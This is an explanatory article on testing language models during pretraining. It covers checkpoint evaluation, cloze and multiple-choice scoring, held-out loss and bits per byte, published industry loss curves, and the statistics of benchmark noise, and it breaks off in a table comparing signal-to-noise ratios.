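# Evaluating language models during pretraining: capability gains, memorisation, lost reliability and the decision to release

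## What can be tested while a model is still being trained

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training a large model takes weeks or months, during which developers save copies of the unfinished model and test them. The tests are meant to show whether the model is getting better, whether it has begun to store its training text word for word, and whether it has lost abilities it had earlier.

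### From random weights to a finished model

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is convenient to follow through training because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of model, one with 7 billion weights (or parameters) and one with 32 billion. At the start of training, a model's weights are random numbers, so its predictions are guesses. The main stage of training uses 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. About three quarters of the text comes from web pages, and most of the rest comes from academic PDFs, code and mathematics.

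Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, proceeds in steps. At each step, the model predicts every token in a batch of text from the tokens before it. For the smaller model, a batch is about four million tokens. An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each weight to make the actual tokens more probable, and moves it slightly that way. The learning rate controls the size of the move. For the smaller model, it rises for 2,000 steps to a peak, then falls smoothly to a tenth of that peak so that the weights settle late in the run.

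A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints partly so that they can recover from failures. When the larger model in Apertus, a Swiss family, produced an undefined error value midway through training, probably because of faulty hardware, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, went back to an earlier state and replayed the data. Researchers also use checkpoints for testing. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from the main stage of Olmo 3, from step 0 to step 1,413,814. It also uses checkpoints from Pythia, an older family, including some from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because so much changes at the very beginning.

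A checkpoint tested while the learning rate is high performs worse than the same model would after its weights had settled, so a mediocre score halfway through training may reflect the learning-rate schedule more than the model. Ettinger and colleagues note that developers can lower the rate to zero at regular intervals to check the progress of a 7-billion-parameter model. This would have cost too much for their 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and tested the average. The developers of Apertus kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. This final drop usually brings a visible improvement, but it brought hardly any in the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues hypothesise that the peak rate had been too low.

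Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows the main one and uses selected material. The term has no standard meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one mixing general text with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. Olmo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, under two per cent of the main stage's total, and a further stage trained the model to handle long documents.

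Mid-training is a small stage, but it raises test scores a great deal. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that the average score on a suite of base-model tests rose from 27.9 to 46.3 after mid-training in one model and from 26.2 to 40.5 in another. *How2Everything* (2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The model's score rose from 0.06 to 1.59 over 1.9 million steps of pretraining, and was 6.39 after mid-training.

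At this stage the model is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer users. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the attempts. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, everything before post-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days, so an error in the base model is expensive to fix if it is discovered late.

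### Two ways of scoring one question

A base model continues the text it is given, whereas a chatbot replies to it. If the text is a question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, the base model may answer it or add four more quiz questions, since either could follow on a web page. Taken at face value, its output can therefore be a poor guide to what it has learned. Testers have two ways around this problem.

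One is to skip the reply and read the probabilities. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, use the question about Earth's core as their example, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options. In the "cloze" version the model sees only the question. The tester puts each option in turn after the word "Answer:" and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

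log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Each additional token can only lower the total, so the raw total favours short answers. Iron is the shortest of the four options, so here the bias helps the correct answer. A common correction divides the total by the number of characters, but the result can depend on how the characters are counted. Suppose a checkpoint gives "iron" a probability of 0.04 and "basalt" 0.009. The natural logarithms are −3.22 and −4.71, so iron scores higher. Divided by four and six letters, they become −0.80 and −0.79, and basalt scores slightly higher. Gu and colleagues also count the space before the word as a character, which puts iron ahead again. Another correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after only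 the word "Answer:", to adjust for options that are unlikely in any context.

In the multiple-choice version the model sees all four options, labelled A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. This removes the problem of length, but the model must first have learned to answer by letter. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. In the lettered version it scored no better than guessing until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores were already improving. Late in training the lettered version did better. On a set of school science questions a strong model, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7 per cent with letters and 69.0 in cloze form.

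TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a report on a competition to design tests for early training, describes the same thing in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Scores on plain MMLU mostly stayed near 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, but rewording the questions as sentences to complete produced a usable learning curve. A flat score early in training on a test answered by letter is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning nothing.

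The other method is to have the model write its answer token by token. A program then extracts the answer and scores it on whether it matches the reference. This is closer to how people use a finished model, and it is harder. Ettinger and colleagues ran several sets of questions both ways. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 49.0 when it had to write the answer and 78.0 when it could choose from a list. Some gaps are too wide to be explained by what the model knows. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 95.8 on the multiple-choice form of a reading test and 12.4 on the written form, which looks more like trouble with the expected format than with reading.

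*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes probability scoring as more common during pretraining and matching of written answers as standard after post-training. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in over 100 languages, likewise scores base models by probability and instruction-tuned models by what they write.

Both methods work better with a few-shot prompt, which places several solved examples before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. The examples help because a base model continues the document it is given, and they make clear what sort of document that is. Gu and colleagues use five hand-picked examples with balanced answers, because a prompt in which four of the five answers are A may bias the model towards A. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared test designs that differed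 in only one respect, on 26 models of 2 billion parameters. Prompts with five examples gave more informative scores than prompts with none in 70 per cent of the comparisons between the two.

Such choices can largely reverse a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two evaluation designs. One counted correct answers in cloze form, and the other measured the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice form. The designs also differed in how they averaged and rescaled the scores. The two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is exact reversal. MADLAD-400, a corpus of web text, came first under one design and last under the other, a disagreement that a developer using only one design would not have seen.

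### What a tester wants to know

Developers test a checkpoint for improvement, memorisation and lost reliability. They track improvement with benchmarks like those above and with held-out loss, which measures how well the model predicts text kept out of its training. To test for memorisation, they give the checkpoint the opening of a passage from the training data and check whether it continues word for word. To find lost reliability, they compare the checkpoint with earlier ones, ideally question by question, because the average score can rise even when the model gets questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

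Developers use the results to make decisions, and the open projects give examples of most of these. The simplest decision is to keep training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had planned to train Apertus on 9 trillion tokens but continued to 15 trillion, which their schedule allowed without any change. Sometimes the data need to be fixed. In trials for Olmo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues used conversations that included the special markers separating the speakers in a chat. The resulting checkpoint scored 0 on a set of school arithmetic problems, against 49.4 for one whose data lacked the markers. Its arithmetic was probably intact, but it had started to put the markers in its answers, and the scoring program could not read them. The team therefore removed the markers from the data.

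In other cases, developers have to change the training recipe. Late in the Apertus run, the developers switched to a coarser number format that made training about 26 per cent faster. After about 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and they returned to the old format. For Olmo 3, the harder choices concerned the mixture of texts. A trial mix heavy in mathematics and code raised the mathematics score to 60.8, against 57.3 for the mix the team finally chose, but lowered the score on multiple-choice questions outside science from 77.4 to 69.6. Tests alone cannot decide which of those models is better, because that depends on what the developer wants the model for.

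Stopping an experiment wastes the fewest resources when the experiment is small. In the standard trial for a new data source, the Olmo team continued training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with a checkpoint that had received only web text. For mathematics, they tested 25 sources in 80 similar short runs and kept five of the sources. The final decision, whether to release the model, differs from these because misreading the results then also affects people outside the company.

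### Why the evidence comes from open models

Anyone with access to a finished model can test how well it performs, but a researcher needs the training text to establish what it has memorised and earlier checkpoints to establish what it has lost. Few developers publish either. Many release "open-weight" models, meaning the final weights and little else. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Apertus 1.5* that the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces, which may rule out even probability scoring. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, used written answers for closed models because their probabilities were not accessible.

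*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, and the 14 fully open releases met 16.1. Part of this gap is built in, because access to data and code is part of what makes a release fully open. Still, even the best open-weight release met only 10 criteria, while the worst fully open release met 14. None of the 41 releases adequately documented the overlap between its training data and its evaluation tests.

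Research on training runs therefore relies on a few model families. Pythia, released in 2023 by the non-profit group EleutherAI, comes in sizes up to 12 billion parameters. OLMo (spelled Olmo since its third version) goes up to 32 billion, and Apertus, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre, goes up to 70 billion. All three publish their intermediate checkpoints and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills appear, uses Pythia, OLMo and another open project, LLM360, for that reason.

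More training checkpoints are becoming available. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *ZGCM-1* (2026) both describe models released with checkpoints from every major stage. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental models, offers 386 full training states, which outsiders can test or use to resume training. A researcher can therefore change a single thing before resuming a run and see what difference it makes.

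These families are not a fair sample. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, let alone the leading commercial systems, and some findings change with model size. When Qian and colleagues moved from their 2-billion-parameter models to models of 7 to 9 billion, the advantage of cloze questions shrank and plain accuracy became a much more useful measure. They call that result suggestive because they had only three larger models. Mostly, only the companies training the largest commercial models can check whether a pattern found in Pythia or Olmo also holds in those models.

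## Held-out loss as a measure of progress

In late 2026 two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published the loss of successive base models on text kept out of their training, which leading developers rarely share. Loss is the quantity that pretraining reduces, so a developer can follow it throughout a run without writing test questions. A loss of 0.91 means little unless the reader knows which text the developer used and how the model divides text into tokens. It also leaves out whatever the model learned after pretraining.

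### From probabilities to one number

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. The average of this value over every token is the cross-entropy loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. Each prediction starts from the real text rather than the model's own earlier guesses.

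For a text of N tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities p1 to pN:

loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a 20-byte text (a byte holds one ordinary English character) consists of four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303. They add up to 4.605, and the loss is their average, 1.151. Half of the total comes from the last token, which the model gave a probability of only 0.1. The perplexity is 3.16, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens.

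Both numbers depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model cuts the same 20 bytes into five tokens and gives the text the same probability, 0.01. It has predicted the text as well as the first model, but its total loss is divided by five.

| | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total negative log probability | 4.605 | 4.605 |
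| Loss per token | 1.151 | 0.921 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Bits per byte | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last row avoids the problem by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total negative log probability / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. In the example, the result is 6.64 bits for 20 bytes, or 0.33 bits per byte, whichever tokeniser the model uses. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes another correction, which raises one model's perplexity to the power of the ratio between the two token counts. Here, 2.51 to the power of 5/4 is 3.16, so the two models again score the same.

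These are bits in the ordinary sense of computer storage. If a model gives a token probability p, a compression program can use the model to store that token in about −log2 p bits. It could therefore shrink the 160 bits of the example to roughly seven, provided that whoever unpacks the file has the same model. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this process, and that other techniques mainly harness it.

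### Choosing text the model has not seen

To build a held-out set, a developer puts aside whole documents before training starts. If the developer put aside random sentences instead, the model could pick up names, facts and phrasing from the rest of the same document. Copies are a bigger problem, because news stories, software licences and popular code libraries appear in thousands of places on the web. The developer also has to remove exact and near copies of the held-out documents from the training data, or the model can lower its loss by remembering them. The set and the procedure then have to stay the same, including how much earlier text the model sees before each prediction, since more context usually makes the next token easier to guess.

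Private text is easier to keep out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI excluded its internal code repository from GPT-4.5's training data and used it for testing. The company preferred loss on such text to scores on public benchmarks, because models trained on huge amounts of web text had often been trained on the benchmark questions or close variants. Even a private repository needs some checking, since companies commonly keep copies of public code libraries alongside their own work, and the model may have been trained on those libraries.

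Outsiders who test open-weight models usually cannot search the training data for the test text, but they can test on recent text instead. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 such models on text that appeared after all their knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data end. Such a test set is useful only for a short time, because the next generation of models may train on it.

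A developer also has to decide what kind of text to hold out. Models pretrained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, fit many other kinds of text unevenly, so a good loss on web pages did not guarantee a good loss elsewhere. Ivanov found more consistent results when he measured loss on three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets. Models that did well on one mixture generally did well on the others, though results on individual datasets were not always so consistent. These findings are compatible with the Common Crawl result because developers now train on much more varied text, and a mixture of several datasets smooths out the oddities of each.

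Averaging over tokens also hides differences between them. In OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, models of different sizes that had reached the same perplexity had made most of their progress on similar tokens. On the remaining tokens, the loss stagnated, or fell, rose and fell again. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly while the model temporarily gets worse on some of the text.

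### Why training loss does not reveal memorisation

In older machine learning, developers often trained a model on the same data over many passes. The training loss kept falling while the held-out loss levelled off and then rose. The gap was a sign that the model was memorising its examples rather than learning patterns that carry over to new ones.

Language models see most of their pretraining text about once. At each step, the model predicts a batch before updating its weights on it, so the training loss on text appearing for the first time measures how well the model predicts unseen text, just as held-out loss does. The two losses stay close throughout the run as long as the training and held-out text come from the same mixture of sources.

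A developer can learn very little about memorisation from that closeness. The training loss records how well the model predicted a passage before learning from it, so it does not reflect what the model stored afterwards unless the passage appears again. Measuring the loss again on old training text would not help much either. Suppose a model has trained on a trillion tokens and can now recite 100 million of them, roughly the length of 800 novels. If the loss on those passages has dropped from 2 to almost 0, the average over all the training text falls by only 0.0002. That change is too small to notice, even though the memorisation might matter a good deal to the owners of the text. A developer has to test particular passages to find memorisation.

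### OpenAI's curve

Comparing checkpoints within one run is fairly simple, because the tokeniser and the held-out text stay the same. Comparing models built years apart, as OpenAI did in November 2026, is harder. Pachocki published the losses partly to argue that developers should adopt loss as a common measure, which could inform shared safety standards.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki also mentions mathematical results from an unnamed model with a loss of around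 0.76. If the losses are natural logarithms per token, as Raschka describes them, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent with GPT-4 and 47 per cent with the unnamed model.

Most of that improvement is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. Losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, and a model that OpenAI was using only internally has a lower loss still.

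Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. They left the internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

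The factor of seven is less certain than the bend itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the range at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. With so few models, individual ones strongly affect the estimate. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, as much as the slower line falls in more than three and a half years. Starting the line at GPT-4 would probably make the early period look flatter and the change in 2026 even sharper. But Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, a larger model, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached before.

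Plotting the losses against dates also makes it impossible to separate better methods from larger budgets. A company could produce a steep fall in loss without any new idea by spending ten times as much on its next model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training.

It is also unclear how much further the loss can fall. No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make choices that the preceding code does not determine, such as what to name a variable. Aubard reports that the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's set is unknown. If it were 0.6, going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove only 8 per cent. A given loss also does not show what a model can do. Pachocki extrapolates to losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which capabilities would appear there.

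### What could have bent the curve

Pretraining at OpenAI may have started to improve faster. This would be surprising, since standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, suggest a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks the figures should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

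A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong offers a less dramatic explanation in a series of posts, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more further runs, possibly overlapping, on computing power it already had. The user presents this as the explanation that others must improve on, without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticises METR for leaving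 it out.

These two accounts imply mostly the same thing about 2026 but different things about what comes next. A backlog would run out, and the curve should then flatten, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it steep. The still lower loss of OpenAI's internal model doesn't show which account is right, because gw's account already allows for several rounds of scaling up.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve, which offers a partial check (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which fits the idea of a backlog at OpenAI quite well. But a stall at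 OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's curve steepened, so if that change is real, there was another cause too. The two companies used different text, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values.

A change of tokeniser may also have distorted the published losses. OpenAI used the cl100k tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and moved to o200k with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the losses may not correct for the change. The newer tokeniser has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to cut a text into fewer, longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If it needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would therefore make the models from GPT-4o onwards look worse than they are, which could hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and would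 exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not produce the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again around that time.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The small size matters less here than it might seem, because every model predicts the same text, so if the text happens to be unusually easy, it is easy for all of them. Chance could produce a steady fall only if the text happened to suit each successive model better than the last.

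Ord also objects that OpenAI's set consists of code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code. Their loss on code could therefore fall quickly while their prediction of other text improved slowly. Ivanov thinks this matters little because his results for code and web text agree closely. But his evidence comes from open-weight models, none of which appear on OpenAI's curve, and it concerns differences between models in general rather than the bend in 2026. OpenAI could answer the objection directly by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

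The drop in held-out loss in 2026 is probably real, since neither the tokeniser nor the size of the test set explains it well. It is much less certain that the drop is the start of a faster trend.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability, so loss does not capture everything that makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the gap equals more than a year of progress among the best models.

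Kaplan makes the same point about large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's summary, he writes that it brought large gains on the Epoch index and almost no change in loss. These curves show the base model's loss, before reinforcement learning, so a developer could spend a year teaching one base model to solve harder problems without changing its position on the curve. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

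Loss can also start to fall faster without a similar speed-up in measured capability. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in METR's own capability index. One might have expected a break, since METR thinks loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December. A model's benchmark results depend both on how well it predicts each token and on how much it gains from writing more of them, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Both indices let models use extra tokens flexibly, so a model can improve its score by using them better while its base loss hardly changes. The balance between these two factors has varied over time across OpenAI's models. This agrees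 with Mowshowitz's reading that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If pretraining then contributed more of the improvement, the total could have kept rising at a steady pace. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of research note that gets less review than its full reports, and testing it would require measuring both factors for each model.

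Ivanov's study puts a rough number on how much loss misses. His 19 open-weight reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He adjusted their losses for differences between tokenisers, then fitted a linear formula:

Epoch score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. The estimate of c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, is 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. Models at a fixed loss thus improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

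The release date stands for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, so the formula cannot separate the contribution of reinforcement learning to the 6.9 points from that of, say, better fine-tuning examples. Nineteen models over 18 months is also a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. He mentions an extreme case in which loss does not reflect capability at all. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be good at nearly everything else.

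## Telling a real gain from noise in benchmark scores

Developers also run benchmarks on their checkpoints, because held-out loss does not show what a model can do. Suppose one checkpoint answers 60 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and a later one answers 62 per cent. The model may have improved, but the benchmark may just happen to contain questions that suit the later checkpoint, or that checkpoint may have got some answers right by chance. The weights also change at every training step, so a checkpoint saved slightly later might have scored 60 per cent again.

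### The choice of questions

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all those its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate how far a score would typically move with a different sample. If n is the number of questions and p the share the model answers correctly, this standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 60 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If the later checkpoint answered a different 1,000 questions, its score would have a similar error, and the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. A 2-point gain is smaller than that, so it is not good evidence that the model improved.

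Normally both checkpoints answer the same questions, so an easy set helps them equally, and the tester can compare them question by question. Suppose the later checkpoint gains 40 questions that the earlier one got wrong and loses 20 that it got right. The net gain, d, is again 0.02, and the calculation becomes:

paired standard error = √(((gained + lost) / n − d²) / n) = √((0.06 − 0.0004) / 1,000) = 0.0077

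The standard error is now 0.77 points. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and this one is 2.6. The same gain would be much less convincing if more answers had changed both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| How the 2-point gain arose | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of 1,000 questions | 2.2 | −2.3 to 6.3 |
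| Same questions, 40 gained and 20 lost | 0.77 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Same questions, 200 gained and 180 lost | 1.95 | −1.8 to 5.8 |

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

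A tester can also work out beforehand how small a gain the benchmark could detect. The minimum detectable effect is usually the true gain that a test would find significant 80 per cent of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 40 questions gained and 20 lost, that is 2.2 points, so the test would miss a true gain of 2 points about one time in four. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions. *olmo-eval* (2026), a testing toolkit from Olmo's developer Ai2, reports a standard error and a minimum detectable effect with every score. It also compares two checkpoints question by question, so a developer can see which answers changed.

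### Luck in the answers

A model usually picks each token of its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from the answers but not the noise from the questions. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and further repeats would help less and less.

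Testers can remove this kind of luck by reading the model's probabilities. Miller advises against another common fix, which is to make the model always choose its most probable token. A model with a 55 per cent chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would then always get it right, and one with a 45 per cent chance would always get it wrong. Repeated runs give the same score, but this method exaggerates small differences between questions, and in Miller's example the remaining variance is three times as large as it needs to be.

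A plot of scores during training can be misleading because every checkpoint answers the same questions, so fluctuations in the curve reflect changes in the answers and the weights but not the choice of questions. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher throughout, but a paired comparison put the difference at only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The averaging helped so much because most of the noise came from the answers rather than from the choice of tasks.

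### Movement of the weights

A model's scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training, when it is improving slowly. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints when they tested models with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. This noise can reverse the result of an experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a method that starts training on artificial data. In one comparison, the method was 2.93 points ahead at step 10,000 but 0.28 points behind on average over six checkpoints, and it led at only two of them. A developer who chooses a checkpoint to release by picking the highest of many noisy scores will probably overestimate the model. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), peak scores measured on 36 questions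 fell by 7 to 11 points when measured on 500.

Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 commonsense questions, and 1.1 on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Madaan and colleagues suggest using this spread to judge whether one data mixture beats another. Wang objects that it leaves out the variation due to which questions a benchmark happens to include, since all ten models answered the same ones.

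The disagreement matters less once the developer decides what to compare. A paired comparison is enough to learn whether one saved checkpoint is better than another, but to learn whether a data mixture reliably produces better models, the developer also needs to know how much results vary between runs of the same recipe. In Wang's own results on Natural Questions, runs that differed only in their random seed produced significant differences more often than chance would explain, so those models probably did differ in ability even though their training recipe was the same.

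### Benchmarks with more signal

Some benchmarks are much better than others at separating good models from bad ones. Heineman and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

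If 25 models score between 36 and 44 with a mean of 40, the signal is the range divided by the mean, or 0.2. If the last checkpoints of one model also average 40, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 0.0125. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 16. Heineman and colleagues calculated this ratio for 30 benchmarks, using results from 375 models according to their abstract (465 according to the main text). They then measured decision accuracy, which is how often small models ranked two sets of training data in the same order as larger models did. The ratio predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

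Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to improve the ratio. One was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 best of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though it left far fewer questions. They also report a 32 per cent lower error when predicting a larger model's score. They suspect that the noisy subjects contain more faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with many known errors were among the 20 noisiest by this ratio. That is weak evidence, because about seven would be there by chance. A test of 16 subjects also gives a less complete picture of what a model knows, even if it is better for comparing training data. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, went further and dropped whole benchmarks whose scores fluctuated too much or did not follow the progress of training.

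Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints had a smaller effect. It raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent, but on most individual benchmarks the change was under one point, and on a few it was slightly negative. Still, averaging requires only some extra testing, and it also helped when Heineman and colleagues compared models partway through training.

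Changing the metric helped most. The new metric, bits per byte of the correct answer, measures how well the model predicted that answer's text instead of whether the model's own answer was right. The table compares it with the usual score for small models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio: usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio: bits per byte | Decision accuracy: usual score | Decision accuracy: bits per byte |
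|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
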